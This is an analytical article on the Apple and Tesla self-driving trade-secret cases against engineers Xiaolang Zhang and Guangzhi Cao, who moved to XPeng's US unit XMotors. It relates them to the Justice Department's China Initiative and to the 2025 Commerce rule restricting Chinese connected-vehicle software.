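# Xmotors.ai and the Apple Trade Secrets Case as Evidence in the Debate over AI Technology Transfer to China

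## What happened in the Zhang and Cao cases?

Xiaolang Zhang and Guangzhi Cao are engineers who worked on self-driving technology in California, Zhang at Apple and Cao at Tesla. Zhang left Apple in the spring of 2018 and Cao left Tesla in January 2019, both for XMotors, the US unit of a Chinese carmaker. Both had copied their employers' files before leaving. Federal prosecutors charged Zhang with stealing a trade secret, and he pleaded guilty in 2022. Cao faced no criminal charges, but Tesla sued him, and they settled in 2021. During the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that prioritised cases linked to China, both cases became part of the American debate over how China acquires artificial intelligence (AI) and related technology.

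The carmaker, XPeng (also called Xiaopeng Motors), makes electric cars in Guangzhou. Henry Xia founded it in 2014 and openly acknowledged Tesla's influence, according to Electrek's *Tesla says Chinese startup Xpeng stole Autopilot source code through former employee*. Its backers include the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Xiaomi. XPeng's wholly owned subsidiary, XMotors, worked on automated driving in Silicon Valley. Tesla's *Complaint* (2019) gives the subsidiary's formal name as XMotors.ai, Inc.

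### Trade secrets and the two federal crimes

A trade secret is business or technical information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secrets are not registered as patents are, so legal protection depends heavily on how the owner handled the information. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Hazards of the Digital Age* that a company that has strict written rules but follows them loosely can lose protection altogether. Cao later emphasized this point.

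Federal law has two separate crimes that cover stealing trade secrets. One of them, theft of trade secrets under Section 1832 of Title 18, applies to a person who knowingly takes, copies or receives a trade secret, intends it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed. The person who benefits can be the thief, so the secret does not have to reach a new employer. No foreign country has to be involved. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

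Economic espionage under Section 1831 requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign instrumentality, which is roughly a body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. A job offer from a private Chinese company doesn't meet that test by itself. The maximum prison sentence is fifteen years.

Prosecutors charged Zhang only under § 1832, which doesn't require proof that a foreign government was involved, and they didn't allege that the Chinese government was. The conviction doesn't rule out Chinese government involvement, but calling the case state espionage requires other evidence.

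### Xiaolang Zhang and Apple

Most of what is publicly known about Zhang's conduct comes from an affidavit by FBI agent Eric Proudfoot in the *Criminal Complaint* (2018). Apple hired Zhang in December 2015 for its secret car project, where he designed and tested circuit boards that analysed sensor data. About 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees had clearance to know about the project. About 2,700, including Zhang, could open at least one of the project's confidential databases.

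During his paternity leave, from 1 to 28 April 2018, Zhang travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back to China and be nearer to his mother, who was in poor health. Later in the meeting he said he planned to work for XMotors. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and brought in Apple's product security staff, who took back two iPhones and a laptop, cut off his access and walked him off the campus.

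Apple's security teams then reviewed Zhang's network logs. He had generated 581 rows of activity in one database on 28 April alone, compared with 610 in the whole previous month. Activity in a second database, which held the project's technical documents, came to 3,390 rows on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 between July 2017 and March 2018. Camera footage showed him entering the project's hardware and software laboratories on the evening of Saturday 28 April and leaving within the hour with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

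Apple interviewed him again on 2 May. He at first denied being on the campus during his leave or removing anything, but retracted the denials when the interviewers told him what they knew. He admitted downloading data from the databases and moving it to his wife's laptop with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware laboratory. Proudfoot records him as saying he took the hardware before his leave, which is hard to reconcile with the footage of the box. He fetched the laptop and the hardware within an hour and handed them over.

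Zhang said he took the hardware because it might be useful in another job at Apple, and he had in fact been negotiating an internal transfer, which never came through. He said he took the data to study it himself, but he told the FBI agents who searched his home on 27 June that he had to return his work laptop when he resigned and wanted to keep access to the files. He denied to Apple that he had sent the data any further.

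On 7 July, agents learned that Zhang had bought a last-minute ticket to China and arrested him at San Jose airport, past the security checkpoint. Later coverage tends to describe this as an attempted escape. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) described him as leaving the country to work for XPeng. The evidence is consistent with either an escape or a temporary visit. He had told Apple that he planned to move his family to Guangzhou soon, but his ticket was a round trip, and by the time of the affidavit he claimed to be already working for XMotors in Mountain View, California.

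Proudfoot based the charge on only one file, a 25-page PDF of electrical schematics for a circuit board in the project, although Apple's reviewers had found a folder of about 40 gigabytes on the laptop. The reviewers had not finished their evaluation, but they had told the FBI that roughly 60 percent of the laptop's data was "highly problematic". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) that the grand jury's indictment of 12 July concerned the same 25 pages. Zhang pleaded not guilty and remained free on a $300,000 bond with a GPS monitor.

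News reports often confuse how much data Zhang took with how much of it was trade secret. Hearing wrote of 24 gigabytes of "highly problematic" data, but Proudfoot never gave that figure, which appears to be 60 percent of 40 gigabytes. No court ever ruled on how much of that material was a trade secret. There is little doubt that Zhang took a large amount of Apple's data, since he told both Apple and the FBI that he did. But apart from the schematic, the claim that the data were trade secrets depends on Apple's own unfinished review.

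In August 2022, four years after the indictment, Zhang changed his plea to guilty on the single count. The court sealed the plea agreement, so the facts he accepted in it are not public. By pleading guilty, he admitted the elements of the offence, which are that he took the secret, meant it to benefit someone other than Apple, and intended or knew that this would harm Apple. Those elements would be met even if he meant to benefit only himself.

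In February 2024, Judge Edward Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days in prison (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft*, 2024). He also imposed three years of supervised release and ordered Zhang to pay $146,984 in restitution. Some headlines misstate the sentence, and the ten years mentioned in stories about the arrest and the plea was the legal maximum.

XMotors said in July 2018 that it had no indication Zhang had ever passed it sensitive information from Apple, according to MacRumors' *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets*, which cited Reuters. The company also said it had dismissed him and was helping the authorities. It handed over confidential documents in the criminal investigation. A company would say much the same whether or not it had something to hide, so the denial is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger alongside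 the government's own documents, because neither Proudfoot's affidavit nor the prosecutors' account of the indictment includes an allegation that XMotors asked for or received Apple's files. Prosecutors later charged two more former Apple engineers, Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang, in separate cases.

### Guangzhi Cao and Tesla

Unlike Zhang's case, Tesla's dispute with Cao was civil, and it involved much more code. Tesla filed its suit on 21 March 2019 and named Cao as the only defendant. It claimed misappropriation of trade secrets under federal and Californian law, breach of his confidentiality agreements and breach of his duty of loyalty. Some reports describe the case as if it were criminal. TechNode's *New details on Tesla suit against Xpeng* (2020) states that Cao pleaded "not guilty to theft charges", but defendants do not enter pleas in civil cases.

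Cao had joined Tesla in April 2017 as a computer vision scientist on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He worked on the neural network, the trained software that interprets images from the car's cameras. According to Tesla, he had access to three sets of source code. About 800 employees could see the firmware, which runs basic functions such as steering and motor control. About 200 could see at least part of the Autopilot code itself. Only about 40 could see the code that Tesla used to train the network.

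Tesla alleged that between March and December 2018 Cao backed up all three, totalling more than 300,000 files and directories, to his personal iCloud account. In early November, while he was looking for another job, he compressed the Autopilot code into .zip files. A message from his wife on 26 November mentioned an offer from Xiaopeng. He travelled to China from 5 to 9 December, and on 12 December he received a written offer to head XMotors' camera perception team. Tesla said that over the same month he deleted more than 120,000 files from his work computer and disconnected it from his iCloud account. He cleared his browser history by 4 January 2019, his last day at Tesla.

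Cao never disputed that he had copied Tesla files, but the two sides disagreed about why he had the code, what happened to it, and whether any of it reached XMotors. In a passage that Electrek quoted from his formal answer of July 2019, Cao admitted uploading Tesla files to iCloud and making the .zip files, but denied the other allegations in that paragraph of the complaint. His lawyers said that he had done "precisely nothing" with Tesla's property.

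Cao testified that everyone on the team used personal devices and cloud storage for work and that he thought this was common practice. He also disputed Tesla's claim that he gave one day's notice, saying he had told his supervisor in late December and offered to stay for a handover.

Cao's account of what happened to the code is harder to accept without question. He said he had tried to delete all of Tesla's material before he left. He had also copied Tesla material to a thumb drive and, according to Steptoe's report of his deposition, said he smashed the drive with a hammer and flushed it down a toilet. Tesla called this "unbelievable" for a man of his technical skill, and pointed out that files deleted from iCloud stay recoverable for at least 30 days by default. Tesla's investigators also found that someone had plugged a SanDisk drive into Cao's XPeng-issued laptop. Cao's thumb drive was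 also a SanDisk, but Tesla argued only that it "could be the same" one. A match would have linked the copying to XMotors, but SanDisk is a very common brand.

Tesla also tried to link the case to Zhang's. Cao had previously worked at Apple, and Tesla produced a text message in Chinese in which, according to Tesla's translation, he guessed that Zhang and XPeng had agreed on a price for the documents beforehand. XPeng responded with a certified translation in which Cao's friend wrote those words and Cao scolded him for giving a bad impression of Chinese people. Cao denied knowing Zhang. In a statement printed in Moloughney (2020), *XPeng Files Motion To Quash, Responds To Tesla's 'Overreach'*, XMotors said it knew of no connection between the two men and accused Tesla of relying on "speculation and stereotypes". Judge Vince Chhabria refused to give Tesla the grand jury material on Zhang and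 called its relevance "speculative and tenuous".

XMotors maintained throughout that it never knew of or encouraged the copying and never received the code. It put Cao on leave the day Tesla sued, collected his devices for forensic copying, and gave Tesla more than 12,000 documents and an image of his work laptop. It became less cooperative in early 2020, when a second subpoena demanded all of its self-driving source code and copies of executives' hard drives. XMotors called this a "fishing expedition" meant to disrupt a young competitor. The complaint has some merit, because the two companies were competing for the same buyers in China. But inspecting XMotors' software was the obvious way to find out whether it contained Tesla's code, and the judge agreed with Tesla on that point.

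Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021, about five weeks before the trial date set in a September 2020 scheduling order in *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao* (Chhabria, 2020). Cao agreed to pay Tesla an undisclosed sum. According to Ren, in *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations*, Cao also apologised to Tesla in the court papers and admitted that he had copied the code and kept it after leaving, but said he had kept it inadvertently and had given it to nobody. Those last two claims are his own account in an agreed filing, and no court made a finding on them. In a separate press statement, Cao, who had left XMotors by then, apologised to the company for the harm that Tesla's lawsuit had caused it.

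### The source-code comparison

XPeng's defenders can cite something stronger than Cao's word. Soon after the settlement, InsideEVs reported in *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* that a neutral third party had compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in XPeng's driver-assistance system, and that Tesla then moved to settle. The court orders confirm part of this account, and if all of it is right, it is the best evidence in either case on whether anything reached XPeng.

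On 27 May 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao* (2020), ordered XMotors to produce the source code Tesla had requested, with its logs, and told the two companies to discuss whether a neutral third party should examine it first. A further order of 29 June, which Steptoe cites, required XMotors to produce the code for review by a neutral third party. XPeng presented this as its own offer. Moloughney (2020), in *Xpeng Calls Musk's Tweets 'Bullying' Tactics, Isn't Taking It Anymore*, wrote that XMotors had "agreed and offered" to submit its code, but did not mention that a judge had already ordered it to.

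TechNode's *Tesla denied access to grand jury materials for ex-Xpeng engineer* (2020) described the plan as a review of source code from both companies, so it is fairly clear whose code the neutral was to read. It is less clear which versions. In that article, the request covers November 2018 "through the present", meaning 2020, but in TechNode's report from a month earlier, it ends after Cao went on leave in March 2019. The end date matters a good deal because Cao worked at XMotors for less than three months, and if a team there had received Tesla's code in January 2019, it might have needed a year or more to build anything from it into a car. Even the longer window could have missed something, since XPeng didn't plan to release the newest version of XPilot until the last quarter of 2020.

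It is also unclear whether the review reached code kept in China. Chhabria excused XMotors from copying the computers of people it did not employ, because Tesla had not shown that XMotors had legal control over them. XMotors therefore did not have to copy the computers of XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, or its president, Brian Gu, who both worked for the Chinese parent. The May order contains no similar ruling on source code. If engineers in California and Guangzhou shared one repository, XMotors could have produced all of it. Otherwise, the review may not have covered the software in the cars that XPeng sold in China.

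InsideEVs cited no filing for the reported result and did not name the neutral. It also printed statements from Cao and XMotors, neither of which mentions a comparison. XMotors said only that Tesla had "failed to find any substantive evidence" against it after two years of discovery, a weaker claim than one would expect from a company that an independent examiner had just cleared. A protective order covered the source code and may have kept XMotors from saying more, or the neutral may never have delivered a formal conclusion.

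Tesla has never publicly accepted such a finding. Its executives in Shanghai declined to comment on the settlement, and the company did not immediately respond to Reuters for *Tesla, ex-engineer settle lawsuit over Autopilot source code*. In November 2020, months after the order for a neutral review, chief executive Elon Musk claimed that XPeng had an old version of Tesla's software, as IANS reported in *Musk says Chinese rival Xpeng 'stole' Tesla and Apple codes* (2020). But Tesla settled on the day its motion for summary judgment was due, agreed to a dismissal that bars it from bringing the same claims against Cao again, and never sued XMotors, though it had spent two years looking for grounds. A company would probably act this way if the review had found nothing, but it might also do so if it had secured an apology and a payment and saw little to gain from a trial.

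## How did the cases enter the US debate over Chinese acquisition of technology?

Zhang's prosecution was open throughout the Justice Department's China Initiative. The FBI arrested him almost four months before Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the Initiative on 1 November 2018, and he pleaded guilty in August 2022, after the department had ended it that February. Cao's case was a private suit by Tesla, not a Justice Department prosecution. Reporters, and advocates who grouped Zhang with two later Apple defendants, did more to bring the two men into the debate than the officials who ran the Initiative.

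### What the Initiative was for

Sessions put John Demers, head of the department's National Security Division, in charge of the group, whose other members included a senior FBI official and five US attorneys. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, Sessions (2018) told the group to identify priority trade-secret cases linked to China and make sure they had enough resources. A Department of Justice fact sheet lists ten goals. Several have little to do with theft, such as screening foreign investment, protecting telecommunications supply chains before the move to 5G, and making China's unregistered political agents register.

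Another goal was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for people who are not intelligence officers but whom it believed China co-opts into transferring technology. Its examples were researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry. Zhang, an Apple engineer, would fit this description only if someone had co-opted him, which prosecutors never alleged.

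Officials also worried about talent programmes, through which the Chinese government pays experts abroad to bring their knowledge to China. Priestap (2018), the FBI's head of counterintelligence, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States* that schemes such as Thousand Talents offered recruits good salaries, laboratories and titles, and encouraged them to steal proprietary information or break export controls. Joining such a scheme is not in itself a crime. Many of the people prosecuted as a result were academics accused of hiding their Chinese income or posts from American funders or the tax authorities.

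### Who cited the cases

Sessions did not mention Zhang or Apple at the launch. He said the department was prosecuting five trade-secret cases in which the theft or attempted theft was for the Chinese government's benefit, named GE Aviation and Trimble as victims, and focused on a new indictment over memory-chip technology from Micron, an American manufacturer. He almost certainly knew about Zhang, because Alex Tse, the US attorney whose office was prosecuting Zhang, was a member of the Initiative and was due to speak next. Sessions more likely left the case out because he wanted examples of theft that benefited the Chinese government, and Tse's office had not alleged that in Zhang's case.

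The fact sheet names no defendants, and Priestap's statement the following month mentions no individual case. In November 2021 the Department of Justice (2021) published a long list of example cases from the Initiative. It includes several people named Zhang and a Li Chen, but neither Xiaolang Zhang nor Jizhong Chen, the second Apple engineer. The list also includes convictions in cases opened before the Initiative, so Xiaolang Zhang's early arrest doesn't fully explain his omission. In one of those cases, Judge Davila, who later sentenced Xiaolang Zhang, convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage in 2020 and sentenced him to 18 months. Xiaolang Zhang was not convicted until after the Initiative had ended.

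In court, prosecutors made narrower arguments. In December 2019 they argued that Zhang and Chen were both flight risks and that the court should keep monitoring their locations, according to MacRumors (2019), which introduced the pair as "Chinese-born former employees". Law360 (2024) reported that prosecutors sought a one-year sentence for Zhang in January 2024 to deter other Silicon Valley employees. That argument would apply equally to an engineer leaving for an American rival.

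Reporters made the China connection more directly. Meyer (2018), in *A Former Apple Engineer Is Facing Up to 10 Years in Jail*, stated as fact that Zhang had stolen secrets, four years before he admitted it, and described him as about to fly to China to work for a new employer. A year later, TechNode (2019) covered Zhang and Cao in the same story and described Cao as "defecting to a Chinese rival". The phrase comes from the Cold War, but Cao had moved between two companies' offices in California. TechNode (2020) was more sympathetic in a long article on XPeng's debt to Tesla, treating the suit against Cao as a dispute over where imitation ends and theft begins, and asking whether Tesla was bullying an admirer.

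The most sweeping use of the Apple cases came much later, in April 2026, when Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that helps companies counter economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "three separate major PRC theft cases" had hit Apple's car programme. In *Written Testimony*, Lyons (2026) complained that the Justice Department had prosecuted the individuals but "not the companies that commissioned the theft". He named no defendant or carmaker in the passage, but Zhang, Chen and Weibao Wang fit the description. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged anything against Zhang or Wang that supports the word "commissioned".

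Lyons added that Apple had abandoned the programme partly because of the espionage. His source was *The Great Heist*, a book by the former intelligence officials David Shedd and Andrew Badger, which ASIS International's *Book Review* (2026) praised for its "case-driven storytelling". Apple kept the project going until 2024, more than five years after the arrests of Zhang and Chen, so the timing does little to support the claim. Shedd's *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House committee two months after Lyons testified, listed self-driving systems among China's targets but did not mention Zhang or Cao.

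### From one Apple case to three

Prosecutors charged Chen in January 2019, less than three months after the Initiative began. The investigation apparently started when a colleague reported him for taking photographs in the workspace of Apple's self-driving team. Chen pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2022) reported in August that he had no trial date, and CBT News gave 29 August as the date of his next hearing. It is unclear what has happened in his case since then, so it would be wrong to count him among the convicted.

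In May 2023, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments to keep advanced technology from hostile states, announced Wang's case as one of its first. According to the indictment in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), Wang was a software engineer on the Apple project when he signed a job offer from a Chinese company's American subsidiary in November 2017. He resigned five months later, in April 2018, without telling his supervisor where he was going. That May, Apple reviewed its access logs and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there.

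Agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View on 27 June 2018, the same day other agents searched Zhang's. Wang told them he had no travel plans. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and he flew out shortly before midnight. His devices held the project's entire source code. By the time prosecutors charged him with six counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets under § 1832, he had left the country and they could not arrest him.

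The allegations against Wang suggest more strongly than anything in Zhang's case that stolen material was of use to a new employer. Most of the files in the charges were last accessed after he had left Apple, while he was working for the subsidiary. But prosecutors did not allege that he passed the files to anyone. They called the parent company only "Company One". Its location in Guangzhou is consistent with XPeng, but other self-driving companies, such as WeRide, are also based there.

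The fact that three defendants came from one project suggests that Apple had a recurring problem with departing engineers, but it is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Zhang and Wang left within weeks of each other, and Apple reviewed the logs that exposed Wang just after it caught Zhang, so the first discovery may well have led to the second. Many new companies in China were also trying to build self-driving cars, and demand for such engineers was high, so several people could have acted separately for the same reason.

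### Can officials blame the state without proof of direction?

In December 2018, Demers argued in *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States* that officials can attribute a theft to the Chinese state when the theft matches the aims of Chinese industrial policy, even if they have no admissible proof that the state directed it.

Evidence of state direction often comes from intercepted messages or informants, and prosecutors may be unable to show it to a jury without exposing the source. When they leave the Chinese government out of a charge, they may therefore be understating what officials know. The state can also cause thefts without ordering them. Mulvenon (2018), in *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*, told the same hearing that informal, "extralegal" transfers of know-how by people in the United States were a far more serious threat than cyberattacks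 and clandestine spying. Shedd later made a similar argument, that China collects technology through a decentralised system guided by broad strategic goals, in which private profit is one of the motives. If Shedd is right, investigators are unlikely to find a state order behind a particular theft.

A match with industrial policy is weak evidence of why a secret was taken. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing issued in 2015, covers ten broad sectors, from information technology and new-energy vehicles to farm machinery and medicine. Zhang's circuit schematic fits the plan, but so would almost any industrial secret worth stealing, including one that an engineer took purely to help his own career, so the match cannot decide between the two explanations. The decentralised theory has a similar weakness, because its supporters can treat both the presence and the absence of state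 contact as evidence for it.

The Micron case shows the difference between proving a theft and proving the state's part in it. It was the department's leading example in 2018 because the technology mattered to Chinese policy and one defendant, the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, was state-owned. The Taiwanese company UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but the court later acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage, the Daily Journal reported. An acquittal doesn't prove innocence, and Demers was talking about situations where admissible proof is missing. Still, the verdict shows that a state-owned beneficiary and a close match with Chinese policy may not be enough to convict. In 2026, Lyons described the case to senators as a plain theft for Fujian Jinhua's benefit and did not mention the acquittal.

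The Initiative's early cases also fit Demers's argument poorly. A review on JD Supra, published six months after the launch, examined the first six new criminal cases that involved both trade secrets and China, including Chen's. Prosecutors had not alleged in any of them that the defendants were agents of the Chinese government or of state-controlled entities. Most of the defendants were looking for jobs with companies in China or starting their own. Four of the six investigations appeared to have begun with the victim company. The reviewer found it "curious" that a programme meant to counter national security threats was relying on § 1832 rather than § 1831.

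That review described six cases as they stood at the time, and one of them soon changed. Xiaorong You, a chemist first indicted in February 2019, was convicted at trial in 2021 of economic espionage as well as trade-secret theft. The review also left out Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer whom prosecutors charged in April 2019 with economic espionage for China's benefit. Prosecutors can thus make allegations about the state late in a case, after investigators have searched a defendant's devices and accounts.

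Prosecutors never charged Zhang with economic espionage, though investigators had four years between his arrest and his plea. The same US attorney's office does bring that heavier charge when it thinks it can prove it. In January 2026 it won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The office's choice of the lesser charge for Zhang is a modest sign that it lacked comparable evidence against him.

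Talent programmes offer a more concrete test because they leave contracts and applications. When prosecutors indicted Haitao Xiang, a former Monsanto employee, in 2019, they alleged that a Chinese talent programme had selected him and that within a year he had quit and tried to take farming software to China. Proudfoot's affidavit about Zhang, Tesla's complaint against Cao and the Wang indictment contain no talent-programme allegations. Zhang and Cao each had an ordinary job at a private company.

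### The Initiative's record and its end

Journalists produced the fullest count of the Initiative's cases, because the department never published a definition of which cases belonged to it. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, compiled a database of 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted, though many cases were still open. Over time the focus had moved from espionage and hacking to "research integrity", which mostly meant cases against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which contains both § 1831 and § 1832.

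The journalists also found that the department removed 39 defendants from its public list shortly after they asked for comment. The November 2021 list is the revised version, so Chen's absence from it doesn't show that officials never counted his case. The JD Supra review had treated the case as one of the Initiative's first.

The department's defenders could point to the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. A few weeks before the database appeared, a jury found him guilty of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. The academic cases went much worse for prosecutors, who in January 2022 dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors also lost most of a trade-secret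 case. APA Justice's *Legal Docket by CourtListener* records that in May 2022 a Boston jury acquitted Haoyang Yu, a former Analog Devices engineer, on 18 of 19 charges and convicted him only of illegally possessing trade secrets.

Matthew Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, closed the Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said he believed genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. But he thought grouping cases under a China label had fed a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family or ethnic ties to the country differently. The department replaced the Initiative with a broader strategy against threats from several states, including Russia and Iran.

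### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in Congress have tried to restore the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to advance a spending package, with an accompanying report that directed the Justice Department to revive the programme. Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the leaders of both appropriations committees to object. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that Tom Cole, the House committee's Republican chairman, defended the language as necessary to counter China. Negotiators removed it in January 2026. *Community Victory* (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2026) credits more than 1,000 professors, researchers and other advocates for their part in the campaign against it. In June 2026 Shedd again asked Congress to revive the Initiative and to reform the legal definition of economic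 espionage.

The engineers' cases support this proposal less than they might seem to. Zhang stole from a major technology company, and his case fits the Initiative's stated purpose much better than a case over a professor's grant form. But the department arrested him before the China Initiative began and obtained his conviction after it ended. It also charged Wang and obtained Ding's conviction without the Initiative in place. Supporters can still argue that a formal priority brings more agents and faster trials, but Zhang pleaded guilty four years after his arrest, and the Initiative was running for most of that time.

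Some defence lawyers think the China Initiative already has a successor in practice. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). He described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and border stops, but said most had not led to charges. Investigations that don't lead to charges leave few public records, so outsiders can't easily check his impression or compare the number with that under the original programme.

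## Do the cases bear on US restrictions on Chinese vehicle software?

The cases have little direct bearing on the restrictions. A Commerce Department rule in force since 17 March 2025 limits Chinese software and communications hardware in cars sold in the United States. From the 2027 model year, it stops a company such as XPeng from selling new cars there without special permission. The officials who wrote the rule worried that Chinese technology entering the country could collect data or interfere with vehicles, whereas the concern in the Zhang and Cao cases was that American technology was leaving. The two concerns overlap mainly in the question of whether Americans can trust a carmaker that the Chinese government can compel to cooperate.

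### From a notice to a rule

In May 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that let the Commerce Secretary prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security later applied that power to cars. The car rule is separate from the export controls the Bureau also runs, which govern technology leaving the country.

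The Bureau of Industry and Security began with a notice on 1 March 2024 that asked the public 35 questions, including which of six vehicle systems to regulate, according to its final rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). Most respondents wanted narrower regulation. The Bureau's proposed rule of 26 September, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), cut the six systems to two. The Bureau announced the final rule on 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and the rule took effect under Trump.

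One of the two systems is the vehicle connectivity system, the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz. This covers cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links. The threshold excludes simpler devices such as most key fobs and tyre-pressure sensors.

The other is the automated driving system, which can do all the driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain places or conditions. These systems are at levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. The definition excludes driver-assistance systems, which are at levels 1 and 2. The rule covers only the software of automated driving systems, because the Bureau thought that regulating their many sensors and processors would disrupt supply chains for little gain in security.

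### Who may not sell what

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) sets out the main prohibitions. From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell a new car containing connectivity or automated-driving software from companies with close enough ties to China or Russia. The ban on importing connectivity hardware with such ties starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

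Carmakers that themselves have such ties face a broader ban, also from model year 2027. They may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there. The Bureau expected its definition of a connected vehicle to cover almost every new vehicle on the American market, so in practice the ban keeps these companies out of that market.

The rule applies only to passenger vehicles, which it defines as those under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so heavy trucks and buses are exempt. Cars from earlier model years are also exempt. The Bureau can also permit whole types of lower-risk transaction, or approve a particular company's application if it decides the company can control the risk.

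XPeng is a private company, but having its headquarters in Guangzhou is enough to bring it under the rule. In one example in the 2024 proposal, an American subsidiary of a private Chinese company counts as Chinese-controlled, as XMotors would. In another, a Chinese-owned factory in the United States fits its cars with software and hardware from a supplier that has no Chinese or Russian ties. The manufacturer still can't sell the cars without specific permission, because it has privileged access to everything in them. XPeng therefore could not avoid the ban by writing its software in California or buying it from an American company.

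### Software coming in and technology going out

The Bureau's two main concerns were data collection and remote manipulation. A car's telematics unit collects and transmits information such as location, speed and the driver's voice. A Chinese supplier with access to the unit could pass the data to its government. Data from many cars could reveal details of critical infrastructure, or how police and military fleets operate. Someone who controlled the software could also disable cars in traffic. The Bureau gave the example of an automated driving system update that opens a door while the car is moving.

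Much of the harm the rule is meant to prevent has not happened. One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese companies had good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the final rule that many of the risks were "forward-looking", but replied that China might decide the strategic benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Because the rule is a precaution, the Bureau didn't have to show that any particular carmaker had done anything wrong, whereas prosecutors could not have charged Zhang without alleging that he had.

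A car could pose either risk without the other. Suppose XPeng had put stolen Tesla code into a model it sold only in China, which no public evidence shows. Tesla would have lost part of its technical lead, but the car could not have tracked or endangered anyone on an American road. If XPeng sold the same model in California, the car could send its owner's movements to Guangzhou even if XPeng had written all the software itself.

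Most of the technology in the two cases also falls outside the systems the Bureau chose to regulate. The charge against Zhang concerned a circuit-board schematic, and the rule leaves out automated-driving hardware. Cao worked on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and the Bureau left such systems out partly because it saw little risk of their leaking data. Tesla also accused him of copying firmware, which the proposal excluded from its definition of covered software. The Bureau chose systems by how much access to a car they would give an adversary, and a component can be very valuable to a competitor without giving such access.

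### Do the rulemaking documents mention the cases?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal does not mention Zhang, Cao or XPeng in its explanation of the risks. Nor does the final rule in its introduction, history of the rulemaking or technical account of the two systems. The proposal refers to stolen technology in one passage, about military-civil fusion, China's policy of using private companies' innovation to modernise its armed forces. In that passage, the Bureau wrote that China sets up firms as channels for "technology transfer, industrial espionage, and intellectual property theft" that would help its military. It cited a 2023 American intelligence assessment, not a court case.

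The proposal also describes an unnamed "prominent Chinese auto manufacturer" with operations in the United States. The Bureau objected to a privacy policy that allowed the company to send customers' data to its headquarters in China.

The Bureau's evidence of hostile Chinese conduct was mostly about hacking. It cited Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers broke into American infrastructure networks and gained access they could use in a later attack. The danger of someone remotely disabling a car is much closer to that campaign than to an engineer copying files before he changes jobs.

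### Are the two concerns connected?

The best argument that the cases bear on the restrictions rests on Chinese law. The Bureau argued that statutes such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017 let the Chinese government compel companies to help its security services, in some cases by building secret access into products sold abroad. Companies are often barred from disclosing such requests. The government could use the same power to demand American drivers' data from a carmaker or American source code that the carmaker's engineers had brought with them.

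The Bureau also pointed out that security standards mostly protect a car against outsiders, not against a manufacturer with privileged access. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on the manufacturer's honesty. If a company had knowingly profited from a rival's stolen code, that would be a fair reason to doubt its promises about customers' data.

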